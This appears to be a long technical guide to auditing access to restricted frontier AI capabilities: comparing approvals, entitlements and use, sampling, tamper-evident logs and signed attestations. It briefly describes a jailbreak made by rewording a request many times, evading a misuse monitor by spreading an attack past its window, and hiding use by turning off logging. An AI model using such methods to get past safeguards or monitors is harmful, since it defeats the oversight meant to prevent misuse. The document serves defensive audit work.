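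Banks have had a similar problem with customers who lack standard documents. FATF (2025) changed its standards to promote financial inclusion, and countries must now allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower. Anthropic's tiers already work a little like this, since Defense Access requires less evidence than Red Team Access. But this approach does little to help a small foreign red team, whose work is high-risk by definition.

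Some people will object to showing an ID. In *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the research firm Forrester expects frustrated users and disputes over privacy and appeals, and suggests that some people will run their own models or switch to ones that don't ask for identification. For a restricted capability, the objection seems weak, because the developer has to know who is using it. How long to keep the ID images is a harder question. Persona stores them, and Anthropic can view them but says it doesn't copy them. US banks can keep just a description of the document, with its type, number and dates, which would expose people less if somebody stole the records. But an auditor can't spot a forged passport from a description. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the images until the next audit has sampled them, and only the descriptions after that.

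## Compare the approvals with the access that exists

A developer can vet every applicant carefully and still give access to the wrong parties, because approving a party and switching on its account are separate steps. The central test of the audit is therefore a comparison of three sets:

- A, the parties approved to use the restricted capability.
- E, the parties entitled to use it, meaning those with an account or credential that works.
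- U, the parties that have used it.

If everything is in order, every party in U is also in E, and every party in E is also in A. The auditor looks for parties that break this pattern.

| In A | In E | In U | What this means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Normal use |
| Yes | Yes | No | Permitted access that nobody is using |
| Yes | No | No | An approved party without access |
| Yes | No | Yes | An approved party using an account or route missing from the entitlement records |
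| No | Yes | No | Unapproved access that nobody has used yet |
| No | Yes | Yes | Unapproved access that somebody has used |
| No | No | Yes | Use that neither list explains, possibly by an intruder |

If a party is in E but not in A, the claim that the developer approved everyone who has access is false. This is true even if the party has never sent a request, but the problem is more urgent if it has.

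A party in U but not in E may have lost its entitlement after using the model and before the auditor extracted the list, or the list may be incomplete. If the auditor can rule out both explanations, the party probably reached the model without using the entitlement system, for example through a forgotten test server.

A party in A but not in E has usually not finished setting up its access. At OpenAI, an individual's access can also be suspended because of their account's security settings while they remain identity-verified, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. But sometimes the developer has enabled the wrong account, giving access to an unapproved company with a name similar to the approved one's. The auditor should therefore compare the parties that appear only in A with those that appear only in E.

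### Define the sets precisely

Each entry should include the party's name and what it may do. If a firm applies for Red Team Access but so far qualifies only for Defense Access, the lower tier, Anthropic grants it Defense Access while reviewing the rest of the application. If someone turned on the Red Team setting for that firm's account too early, comparing names alone would not reveal the mistake. The auditor also needs to know which approvals include others. An organisation approved for Daybreak Red can also switch on Daybreak Blue, so having Blue enabled on its account is not an error.

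A and E describe a single moment but U covers a period, so an auditor should compare each request in U with the approvals in force when the company sent it. Suppose a company used the model on 4 October and its approval ended on 10 October. An auditor who compared October's logs with the access list of 3 November would wrongly report unapproved use.

The result also depends on whose approvals go into A. If Anthropic did add 50 organisations in June without promptly telling the government, as officials reportedly alleged, an auditor could have found no mismatch using Anthropic's own list but would have found 50 using the government's.

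The comparison assumes the approvals are valid, so it can't detect one that should not have been granted. OpenAI recently corrected a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts and told their holders to reapply. If the faulty process had recorded these people as approved, A and E would have matched before the correction, and only a check of the approval files could have found the problem.

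Comparisons like this are routine in government computing. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes an account-management control, AC-2. It requires an organisation to give access only on a valid authorisation, monitor how people use accounts and review the accounts at regular intervals. *FISCAM* (2026) explains how to test this. It is the information-systems audit manual of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditor takes a system-generated list of accounts and compares each account's privileges with those documented for the user.

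### Match records that name a party differently

The approval system might list "Northgate Power Ltd", the entitlement system "org_7Kq2", Amazon a 12-digit number and the logs an engineer's email address. Before comparing anything, the auditor has to establish that all four refer to the same party. The best tool is a table of identifiers, with the dates on which each connection began and ended:

| Level | Identifier | Where to find it |
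|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Business registration number | Application and official register |
| Customer organisation | Organisation ID | Developer's approval and entitlement systems |
| Part of the organisation | Workspace, project or role ID | Developer's entitlement system |
| Cloud account | AWS account ID, Google Cloud project ID, or Microsoft subscription and directory IDs | Developer's record of linked accounts and the cloud provider |
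| User or program | Login, key or token ID, with a named person responsible | Developer's logs and the customer's staff records |

Small differences between identifiers can cause false alarms. When a customer links a Google Cloud project, Anthropic asks for the project ID, not the project number. If a Google record shows only the number, the auditor needs another record that matches it to the ID.

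The auditor should match approvals with access at the level where the approval applies. For Anthropic's customers, that means matching by organisation ID rather than by company registration number, which several organisations may share.

Software that matches similar names can speed up the work, but a false match does more harm than a missed one. If the software fails to connect two spellings of Northgate Power Ltd, someone will notice the unmatched account and sort it out. If it wrongly connects Northgate Power Ltd with Northgate Power Services Ltd, the second company drops out of the results and nobody has a reason to check it. The auditor should therefore accept automatic matches only on exact identifiers, and have a person confirm any match that depends on a name.

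Some credentials belong to programs and have no obvious holder. GAO's list of account types includes shared, emergency, temporary and service accounts as well as individual ones. The records NIST lists for assessors to examine include active accounts with the name of the individual associated with each. An auditor can apply this to a program's key by asking who is responsible for it. If nobody is, the key has no approved holder, even if it is in an approved company's account.

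The developer's records are not enough to check individual users' access. GAO has auditors compare enabled accounts with a list of people who recently left, but the developer doesn't know who has left its customers' staff. The auditor could ask a sample of customers for the names of people who recently left and check whether any of them can still sign in.

### Show that the list of entitlements is complete

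If an account is missing from the extract of E, comparing the extract with A won't reveal the omission. The developer's staff could leave an account out deliberately, but a mistake is more likely. A query for accounts marked "active" might skip accounts marked "trial" that still work. Some database tools return only the first 1,000 rows by default, which would cut 200 credentials from a list of 1,200.

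The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American listed companies. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, its standard on evidence, auditors must test whether information produced by the company is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it. Evidence that the auditor obtains directly generally counts as more reliable. For an access list, the procedure could be:

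1. Run the query on the live system with a read-only account, or watch an engineer run it. Keep the exact query, the time and the number of rows.
2. Remove the query's filters one at a time, run it again and account for every extra row.
3. Start from other records, such as invoices and support requests, and look for those accounts in the extract. This is the reverse of tracing an account to its approval, and it can find accounts that the extract omits.
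4. Reconcile the total with the previous extract. If there were 1,140 credentials on 1 October and staff have since created 210 and revoked 150, there should now be 1,200. If the extract has 1,188, the auditor needs to find the other 12.

The auditor should then compare the extract with billing and cloud records. E should include every party that paid for the restricted model, for the period it paid for, and every cloud account that the provider has enabled. The billing comparison covers only paying customers.

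These checks are useful only if the records are independent. If the billing system takes its list of customers from the entitlement system, an account missing from one will be missing from both. The auditor should find out how each system gets its data before treating agreement as evidence.

Cloud records should come straight from the cloud provider, because someone could have edited them if they come through the developer. When a company gives its auditor electronic records from an outside source, the PCAOB requires the auditor to understand where the records came from and how the company handled them. The auditor must then test whether the company changed the records or test its controls over them. This requirement applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). An access auditor could meet the same standard by asking Amazon to confirm the number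 of accounts and a few account IDs chosen at random.

### A worked comparison

In this invented example, a developer has 120 approved organisations on 3 November. At 10 a.m. the auditor extracts a complete list of 1,200 live credentials and compares all of them with the approvals:

| Result | Credentials |
|---|---|
| The organisation ID belongs to an approved party | 1,131 |
| An approved party has linked the cloud account | 47 |
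| The ID is an old one, from before an approved party's merger | 16 |
| No approved holder | 6 |

A computer can settle the first 1,178. The auditor settles the next 16 by reading the approval file, which shows that the developer reviewed the merged company and extended its approval. The other six are genuine mismatches:

- Two belong to a consultancy whose approval ended on 30 September. It used one of them on 12 October.
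- One belongs to Harbour Rail Ltd. The developer had approved a different company, Harbour Rail Systems Ltd.
- Two belong to a demonstration account that an employee of the developer set up for a conference.
- One has no owner in any record, and somebody used it on 19 October.

Nine of the 120 approved organisations have no live credential. Eight haven't finished setting up access. The ninth, Harbour Rail Systems, has been asking the developer's support staff why it can't use the model.

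The developer should revoke all six credentials immediately, investigate the one without an owner first, and work out afterwards how the mistakes arose. The ownerless credential could belong to a criminal, so the developer should not be reassured that 99.5% of its live credentials belong to approved parties.

### Why a sample would probably miss the faults

Suppose the auditor had checked a random sample of 60 credentials instead. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of finding exactly x faulty items in a sample of n, drawn from a list of N items of which K are faulty:

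P(x) = C(K, x) × C(N − K, n − x) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The auditor misses every fault when x = 0, and the formula becomes:

P(0) = C(1194, 60) / C(1200, 60)

= (1140/1200) × (1139/1199) × (1138/1198) × (1137/1197) × (1136/1196) × (1135/1195)

≈ 0.73

In the second line, the auditor misses all six faulty credentials only if they are all among the 1,140 that the auditor didn't choose. The chance that the first is among them is 1,140 in 1,200. If it is, the chance for the second is 1,139 in 1,199, and so on.

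The auditor would therefore miss all six about 73% of the time. Larger samples do better, but only slowly:

| Credentials sampled | Chance of missing all six |
|---|---|
| 60 | 73% |
| 120 | 53% |
| 299 | 18% |
| 471 | 5% |
| 600 | 1.5% |

The auditor needs to sample 471 credentials, almost two-fifths of the list, for a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty credential. With that sample, the auditor would find between two and three of the six faulty credentials on average, and all six less than half a percent of the time. If only one credential were faulty, the auditor would need to sample 1,140 for the same 95% chance of finding it.

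For long lists, where removing one item barely changes the rest, auditors often use the simpler formula (1 − p)^n for the chance that a sample of n items is clean, where p is the faulty share of the list. By this formula, a clean sample needs at least 59 items to support "under 5% faulty" at 95% confidence, and at least 299 to support "under 1%". The confidence level means that if 1% of the list were faulty, fewer than one in twenty samples of 299 would be clean.

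A single fault in the sample weakens the conclusion considerably. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from the American accountants' sampling guide, gives an upper limit on the fault rate of 1.0% for 300 clean items and 1.6% if one of the 300 has a fault. Shorter lists need slightly smaller samples. In a worked example from *Planning*, a guide to sampling software, 94 clean items are enough to support "under 3%" for a list of 1,000, whereas the calculation for long lists gives 99.

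On a list of 1,200, a fault rate under 1% still allows for as many as 11 unapproved credentials. In the example, an auditor who drew 299 clean items would correctly report that less than 1% of the list was faulty, but the six unapproved credentials would keep working.

### When to compare everything

Auditors should compare the whole list of credentials with the approvals, which takes a computer seconds once the identifiers are in place. Ordinary auditing standards support this. PCAOB gives automation as one reason to examine a whole population, and GAO notes that automated tools make it possible to test every item.

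Sampling is still useful for the approval files behind the 120 organisations, because reading them all would take 24 weeks at one working day per file. Reading 47 would take less than ten weeks. If all 47 are clean, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence, by the hypergeometric formula, that fewer than six of the 120 are faulty. If one of the 47 is faulty, the auditor can't draw that conclusion and should read more files.

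The auditor may sensibly read every file in the riskiest group, such as organisations with access to test power grids, but should report the results separately from the random sample because they can't be generalised statistically to the other files. GAO also has auditors consider splitting the population when different units apply a control in different ways. If one team approves direct customers and another approves cloud customers, a clean sample drawn mostly from the first team's files would be weak evidence about the second team's.

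Auditors still need to sample the approval files even if they compare every credential with the approvals. An employee who wanted to give a friend access could create an approval along with the account. The two records would match, but the approval file might contain no evidence that the friend's company exists.

### Repeat the comparison on unannounced dates

A comparison on 3 November is weak evidence of who had access in August. If staff know the date in advance, they can close unapproved accounts the night before. The PCAOB warns that people may carry out a procedure differently when they are being observed, so the auditor should repeat the comparison unannounced.

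Suppose an unapproved account is open for 30 days of the year. A comparison on one random date has about an 8% chance of catching it. Four random dates raise this to 29%, and 12 raise it to 64%. Choosing one random date in each calendar month is a little better than choosing 12 from the whole year, because it always catches any account that stays open for a full calendar month.

Even daily comparisons could miss an account that was open for an hour. To find such accounts, the auditor needs the entitlement system's history of changes. The auditor can start from an early extract and apply each grant and removal in order to get the list of entitlements at any moment. A computer can then compare every version of that list with the approvals in force at the time.

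This works only if the history is complete, and the unannounced comparisons help test that. The auditor can use the history to reconstruct the list for 14 August, then compare it with the extract taken that day. If a credential appears in the extract but not in the reconstruction, the system failed to record a change or someone altered the record.

A surprise comparison is easiest if the auditor can run the query alone. If she has to ask an engineer for help, she gives the developer some warning, perhaps an hour. She should then check which accounts staff closed between her request and the extract. Most closures will be routine, but an unapproved account closed in that time needs an explanation.

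Some comparisons are worth running just after a rule changes. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow static or long-lived API keys for Defense Access, so an auditor could look on the 16th for keys that still work. OpenAI had a similar deadline on 1 October, when existing individual Daybreak users needed a qualifying hardware security key to keep their access. The next day, an auditor could have checked every individual account with access against the list of registered keys.

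The developer may also run its own comparisons, which can let it fix mistakes without waiting for the auditor. If it runs them weekly, GAO suggests testing five to nine of the year's 52. The auditor could rerun those comparisons from the saved data to see whether staff found the same mismatches, and then check that they closed the accounts.

### Measure how long access outlasts approval

For every approval that ended during the audit period, the auditor should record when it ended and when the party's last credential stopped working. The difference is the removal delay, which shows how long, if at all, the party kept its access after the approval ended.

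The time at which staff changed a setting is not an accurate enough record of when access changed. According to OpenAI, changes to a project's Daybreak setting can need about 15 minutes to take effect, and changes to a role about 10. Existing keys or tokens might keep working for longer. The auditor can measure the delay by having the developer withdraw approval from a test account, then sending a request from that account every minute that depends on the restricted setting, until one fails.

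NIST's control requires organisations to disable expired accounts but lets them choose the deadline. In the Texas A&M system, the Corpus Christi campus's *AC-2(3) Account Management* sets a limit of 24 hours, while Tarleton State University's *AC-2(3): Access Control* allows 180 days for everyone except students. A developer that promises only to "follow NIST" has therefore not committed to removing anyone quickly, so the audit criteria need their own limit, such as one hour.

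An average delay can be misleading. Suppose 20 approvals ended during the period. The developer removed access within half an hour in 17 cases and after a day in two. The last case is the consultancy from the example, which still had access on 3 November, 34 days after its approval ended. An auditor who averaged only the completed removals would get about three hours and leave out the worst failure. It is better to report how many cases exceeded the limit and the longest delay, counting the consultancy as "at least 34 days", and to mention that the consultancy used the model during that time.

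The auditor also has to decide when to start measuring how long it takes to remove access. If a tester leaves an approved firm on Friday, the firm tells the developer on Tuesday, and the developer closes her account ten minutes later, the developer acted quickly, but the tester kept her access for four days after leaving. NIST's assessment procedure covers these steps separately, with one test for notifying account managers when someone leaves and others for disabling accounts. An access audit should do the same, because the firm has to fix delays in reporting departures and the developer has to fix delays in closing accounts.

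Exact times would also help to check claims such as the one that Anthropic "immediately" complied when the White House asked it to cut off SK Telecom. An auditor could report the number of minutes between the request and SK Telecom's last successful use of Mythos.

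## Test whether the logs are complete and unaltered

Comparing approvals with use depends on the developer's logs. If an entry is missing or altered, the comparison may miss an unapproved party, so the auditor should test the logs before relying on them.

Developers keep access records, which contain the time of each request, the account that sent it and the model that answered, and content records, which contain the prompts and outputs. The auditor needs content records mainly to test whether customers stayed within scope. Developers tend to delete these within weeks because they can expose a customer's secrets. They can keep access records for years at much less risk.

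### The fields an auditor needs

For each request, the access log should have these fields:

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time, in one time zone | Was the approval in force when the request arrived? |
| Organisation ID, with the workspace or project | Which party's account was it? |
| User or program ID | Who sent the request, and was that person on the approved team? |
| Credential ID | Had the key or token already expired? |
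| Product or cloud route | Which other company should have a matching record? |
| Model version and safeguard setting | Did the request reach the restricted capability? |
| Network address | Did the request come from a place the customer normally uses? |
| Result | Did the system answer, refuse or fail? |
| Amount of text | Does the log agree with the bill? |
| Entry number | Has anyone removed an entry? |

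The log should record the safeguard setting the server applied, because OpenAI's older models can apply a Daybreak tier that the customer never requested. The credential ID should be a label for the key, not the key itself, so that people who read the log can't use the key. The log should also record each change to entitlements, including the old setting, the new setting and who made the change.

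Anthropic gives customers a log called the Activity Feed, which they read through its Compliance API. A sample record in Anthropic's *Compliance API* has an ID, a time, an organisation ID and the email address of the person who acted. Email addresses change, so *Design your compliance integration* recommends matching people by a permanent user ID. Otherwise an auditor could mistake an engineer whose email address changed with her surname for two people, one of them unapproved.

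Entries stay in the feed for six years, but Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* warns that recording starts only when the customer first enables the Compliance API. A customer that enabled it in October can't recover activity from September. A developer could prevent such gaps by requiring customers to enable the feed before it approves their access. The government edition of Anthropic's *Compliance API* says the feed is already on by default for government customers, and gives sign-ins, role changes and new keys as examples of what the feed covers. An auditor shouldn't assume that it also covers every request to a model, and will probably need Anthropic's internal logs for those.

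Any query to the feed creates an entry in it, normally within a minute. As an easy first test, the auditor can run a query, write down the time and check that the entry appears with the right key ID.

### Most of the content is gone before the audit

Since 9 June Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days by default, then deleted them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In one kind of jailbreak, for example, an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times until a version gets past the safeguards.

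Anthropic chose this policy to detect misuse as it happens, and it doesn't suit an annual audit. An auditor who arrives at the end of the year can read about 8% of the year's content. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*, but these are the ones its safety systems caught, so an auditor can't use them to find what the systems missed.

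Four well-spaced visits would reach up to 120 days of content, and monthly visits would reach nearly the whole year. Alternatively, the developer could store 20 random conversations a day, or 7,300 a year, in encrypted form until the auditor had read them. The auditor should supply the random numbers after each day ends, so that nobody at the developer can know in advance which conversations will be sampled. Customers would have to agree to this, and some banks and law firms probably wouldn't.

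Other customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not store their prompts. Anthropic doesn't offer the older form of this arrangement for Mythos unless it expressly authorises an exception. Even for customers with zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the automated filters that look for misuse. OpenAI treats account details, usage statistics and billing as separate from customer content. A developer therefore can't use zero data retention as an excuse for having no access records.

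### When the customer holds the content

Both companies have recently built systems that let software look for patterns of misuse over time without the developer keeping the content, so an auditor has to look elsewhere for evidence.

Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a customer can store its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), the software reports a suspicious pattern to the customer as a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the safeguards, so an auditor would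 have to ask Amazon or Google how they work.

OpenAI's equivalent is Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI sees only its category and severity. An auditor at OpenAI can count these alerts. If OpenAI received 14 severe alerts about approved parties, the auditor can ask what it did about each one.

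| Arrangement | Who holds the content | Who can review an alert | What an outsider can check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Mythos | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on platforms they run | A few approved reviewers at Anthropic | Access records, and up to 30 days of content with permission | In force since June |
| Anthropic's EFS | The customer | The customer | Access records, plus content and alerts if the customer agrees | Public beta since late November, with Microsoft Foundry to follow |
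| OpenAI's default | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI | Access records, and recent content with permission | In force |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer, with only category and severity visible to OpenAI | Access records and OpenAI's alert counts, plus content if the customer agrees | Previewed in August, and open to approved customers by late November |

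OpenAI also has a version in which it stores the content in encrypted form and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. An auditor of this version would have to test the monitoring without reading the content.

Customer storage is good for privacy, but the auditor is checking the customer's own conduct. An employee who attacked a supplier's servers without permission could delete the conversation, or her employer could destroy the encryption key. The developer's terms should therefore require customers to keep the content for a fixed period and show a sample to the auditor. If a customer refuses, the auditor should report that it could not test that customer's use.

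The monitoring also needs testing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted in September that Anthropic hadn't disclosed the length of the rolling window. If the window were seven days, someone could avoid notice by spreading an attack over a month. Anthropic has reason to keep the figure from attackers, but could give it to an auditor in confidence. The auditor also needs to know which version of the software ran on each date. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems of such systems, along with appeals and incidents.

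### How to make changes to a log visible

Anthropic says that a "tamper-proof" log, which reviewers can't change, records every time a reviewer reads a customer's retained data. But the engineers who maintain the log might still be able to change it. It is hard to protect a log from everyone who runs the computers it is on. A more realistic aim is a tamper-evident log, where an outsider would find out about any change.

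These logs depend on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a 32-byte hash. Changing a single letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain:

1. The system hashes the first entry.
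2. It joins that hash to the second entry and hashes the two together.
3. It repeats this for every new entry, each time including the previous hash.
4. At the end of the day, the developer sends the latest hash to the auditor.

If someone later changes the second entry, every hash from there on changes, and the last hash no longer matches the auditor's copy. The auditor must keep that copy somewhere the developer can't reach. Without that copy, the person could recalculate the chain and the auditor couldn't detect the change.

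A chain is slow to check. To verify one old entry in a log of a million, the auditor may have to recalculate nearly a million hashes, and needs all the later entries to do it, including other customers' records. A Merkle tree, invented by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing entries in pairs. With four entries, e1 to e4, and a hash function H:

h1 = H(e1), h2 = H(e2), h3 = H(e3), h4 = H(e4)

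h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4)

root = H(h12, h34)

The root is a fingerprint of the whole log, and the auditor keeps a copy.

Suppose the auditor wants to check that e3, a request from a water company, is in the log. The developer supplies e3, h4 and h12. The auditor hashes e3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get a root. If this matches the saved root, e3 was in the log when the developer calculated the saved root. This is called an inclusion proof, and it doesn't require the auditor to see anyone else's entries.

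A consistency proof shows that the developer only added to the log. Suppose the log had three entries on Monday, and the auditor saved its root, H(h12, h3). On Tuesday the log has four entries, and the auditor saves the new root. The developer supplies h12, h3 and h4. The auditor recalculates Monday's root from the first two and Tuesday's root, H(h12, H(h3, h4)), from all three. If both results match the saved roots, Monday's three entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

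Inclusion proofs stay short because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below. A million entries need 20 levels of pairing, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, and a proof contains at most one hash from each level. A proof therefore has at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. For a billion entries, the maximum is 30 hashes.

The same technique could protect content that customers hold. When a request arrives, the developer could hash the prompt together with a random number that the customer keeps, and record the hash in the access log. If an auditor later asked for the prompt, the customer would have to produce the text and number that give the same hash. The customer could still delete the prompt, but couldn't replace it with a more innocent one. Without the random number, someone could guess short prompts and hash each guess until one matched.

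### The precedent of Certificate Transparency

Merkle trees already protect a much larger set of records, logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, created a false certificate for Google's website, and someone used it to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public, tamper-evident logs in which anyone can look for certificates issued in their name.

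In 2015, public logs of website certificates exposed a faulty audit by Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. That September, Google found that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Symantec investigated and reported 23 improper test certificates, but Google's staff found more after a few minutes with the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164, as well as 2,458 for domain names that nobody had registered.

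A developer can't publish its access log in the same way, because that would identify its customers, but it could let each approved party search its own entries. A power company would quickly notice requests at 3 a.m. from an employee who had left. The developer could also publish the log's root every day, since a root reveals nothing about the entries. This would prevent the developer from keeping two logs and showing one to the auditor and the other to the regulator, because the logs would have different roots even if each passed every proof.

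### Events that nobody logged

A valid Merkle tree shows that nobody removed or changed an entry after the developer shared the root, but not that every request produced an entry. If an engineer switches off logging on one server and gives a friend access to it, every proof will still succeed.

Certificate Transparency reduces this problem with a rule in the browser. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed promise to include it, usually within a day. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new public certificates that come without such promises, so a certificate authority has little reason to hide one. A developer could similarly set its servers to answer requests only after the log returns a receipt. This would be a weaker check, because the developer controls both the server and the log, whereas certificate authorities don't control Chrome. An engineer who could switch off logging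 could probably switch off this rule too, unless hardware attestation proved which software the server was running.

The auditor therefore has to compare the log with records from elsewhere:

- The bill. If a customer paid for 40 million words in October and the log accounts for 31 million, the log is incomplete. Small differences are normal because a request sent just before midnight may appear on the next day's bill.
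- Cloud providers' meters. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS can see their activity in Amazon's own audit log, CloudTrail, and pay through Amazon's marketplace, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Platform on AWS* (2026). But AWS (2026) states that Anthropic operates this service and processes the data outside Amazon's security boundary. Some of the usage figures may therefore come from Anthropic, and the auditor should find out which ones Amazon measures itself.
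- The serving hardware. The chips that run the model have to do the work whether or not anyone logs it. The auditor can compare the text they generated with the total in the log.
- Customers' own records. A company's network equipment can count the requests its staff send to the developer. This comparison can find missing entries for that company but is no help with an intruder who has no account.
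- Planted requests. The auditor sends requests at known times through every route on the inventory, including some that should fail, and looks for each one in the log.

Planted requests are good at finding accidental gaps. If a fault made the system lose 2% of entries at random, 200 planted requests would have a 98% chance of revealing it. They are much worse at finding deliberate gaps, because someone who hides a friend's requests will leave the auditor's in the log.

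The hardware comparison is the best way to find deliberate gaps, but it isn't precise. Servers also run automatic tests and repeat failed requests, so the totals never match exactly. If a model produces five billion words a day and the auditor can match all but 1% of them to log entries, tests or repeated requests, up to 50 million words could still be unlogged, enough for many cyberattacks. The comparison works better on a small group of servers that runs only the restricted model, where the same amount of hidden use would be noticeable.

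Hiding an account from all these checks would mean altering the log, the bill, the cloud provider's records and the hardware totals. Someone with broad powers inside the developer might be able to alter all of these except the cloud provider's records, which would require outside help.

### Comparing lists that neither side will show

Sometimes the auditor can't get both lists. A government might have a classified list of companies it suspects of working for a foreign army and want to know whether any of them are a developer's customers. The government won't show the developer its list, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the names of all its customers.

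They can solve this with private set intersection. Each side scrambles the names with its own secret number, and the order of scrambling doesn't affect the result. If they exchanged hashes of the names instead, the developer could hash every company in the public register and see which hashes matched the government's.

In a toy version, both sides use the same public rule to turn each company's registration number into a small number. One company on both lists becomes 3. The government's secret number is 5 and the developer's is 7. To scramble a number, each side raises it to the power of its own secret number, divides the result by 23 and keeps the remainder.

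1. The government scrambles its 3. Since 3^5 is 243, the remainder is 13, and it sends 13 to the developer.
2. The developer scrambles the 13 with its own secret. The remainder of 13^7 is 9, and it sends 9 back.
3. The developer also scrambles the 3 on its own list. The remainder of 3^7 is 2, and it sends 2 to the government.
4. The government scrambles the 2. Since 2^5 is 32, the remainder is 9.

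Both routes give 9, so the government knows the company is on both lists. A different company that the rule turned into 4 would end up as 16. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work backwards from the scrambled value to the name.

The method still reveals some information. Each side can see how many entries the other sent, unless they add dummy entries. The government learns which of its suspects are customers, as intended. If the developer received the result instead, it would learn which of its customers the government suspected and could warn them. Repeating the comparison can reveal more, because a new match on Tuesday suggests that the customer joined since Monday. The government could also cheat by putting every bank in the country on its secret list to learn which of them use the model.

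The developer could cheat more simply by leaving a customer off its list. An auditor would first have to check that list against the developer's entitlement records, then confirm that the developer used the same list in the comparison.

If the list is of approved parties, the developer should receive the result. It already knows its own customers, so it would learn only which of them the government had approved.

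When each list has only a hundred or so names, as with the institutions in Annex A, it would be simpler to have one auditor with a security clearance read both. The auditor could also spot two spellings of the same company's name, which private set intersection would miss because it finds only exact matches. Private set intersection makes more sense when the comparison has to run every day, or when a developer and a foreign government can't agree on an auditor.

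## Decide how far to trust signed statements and hardware proofs

An auditor who compares logs with bills and hardware totals still has to take the developer's word for which software its servers run, and the customer's word for what happens in its offices. Signed evidence can cover some of this. The industry calls nearly all such evidence "attestation", but the signature may come from a customer, an accounting firm or a computer chip, and the auditor has to trust someone different in each case.

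### What customers sign

When an organisation applies to the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic has it attest to a set of security controls. Some of these are much easier to check than others:

| Control | Tiers that require it | Better evidence than the customer's word |
|---|---|---|
| API keys replaced at least every seven days | All | Key settings in Claude Console |
| Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) | All, in a form that resists fake login pages for the upper two, and for Defense from 15 December | Settings of the customer's sign-in system |
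| Accounts on the company's email domain | Red Team, Specialized | Email addresses in Anthropic's records |
| Devices that the organisation controls | Red Team, Specialized | The customer's device inventory, compared with its login records |
| Limits on outgoing network traffic | Red Team, Specialized | An attempt to reach a blocked address from a tester's computer |
| Background checks | Red Team, Specialized | Dated confirmation from the screening company |
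| Single sign-on, and managed devices with malware protection | Specialized | Sign-in settings and device-management records |

Claude Console enforces the rule about API keys. For Defense Access, it currently allows only keys that expire within seven days, and a Red Team or Specialized workspace stays inactive until the customer has turned API keys off. For these workspaces, the auditor can read the settings instead of relying on the customer's promise about keys.

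Anthropic wants customers to replace keys with short-lived tokens, as it describes in *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). A customer's program first gets a signed token from the customer's own identity system. Anthropic checks the signature, compares the token with rules the customer has set, and issues a temporary token. The audit log records each exchange. Replacing keys removes the risk that an old one will turn up on a former contractor's laptop, but Anthropic now depends on the customer's identity system. If an administrator there lets the contractor's program use the red team's identity, Anthropic will receive a valid token.

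For the other controls, an auditor could choose ten customers at random and ask each to demonstrate one control on a video call the next day. A company that limits its testers' network traffic can show this in five minutes by having a tester try to open a blocked website.

The auditor also has to consider when the customer signed, because Anthropic requires everyone who joins the approved team later to meet the same security requirements. A firm could sign truthfully in October, then hire a tester in December and break its promise by letting her start before her background check comes back.

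Customers can't edit an application after submitting it, but they can download a copy. The auditor should ask the sampled customers for their copies and compare them with Anthropic's. A difference could mean that someone changed the file later to make a weak application look stronger.

Signed statements are still worth collecting because a false one gives the developer a clear reason to withdraw access and makes a particular organisation responsible. For managed services, Anthropic also asks for the name and title of the company officer who signs off. An officer who has to sign a claim about background checks may well ask the personnel department whether it is true. But an audit report should treat an untested statement as a promise by the customer, not as a control the auditor found working.

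### What a SOC 2 report covers

A SOC 2 Type II report is better evidence, because an outside accounting firm has tested the company's controls over a period. An auditor may find one in a red team's application or in the developer's own files. The report may not cover the whole company.

The company's managers write much of what the accountants test against. A Type 2 report includes a description of the company's system and the managers' written assertion that the description is fair, according to a witness's written statement to the Department of Labor (2022). The accountants then give an opinion on the description and on the controls stated in it (Cloud Security Alliance, *Industry Leadership*). If the description omits the process for approving users of a restricted model, the accountants have no reason to test that process.

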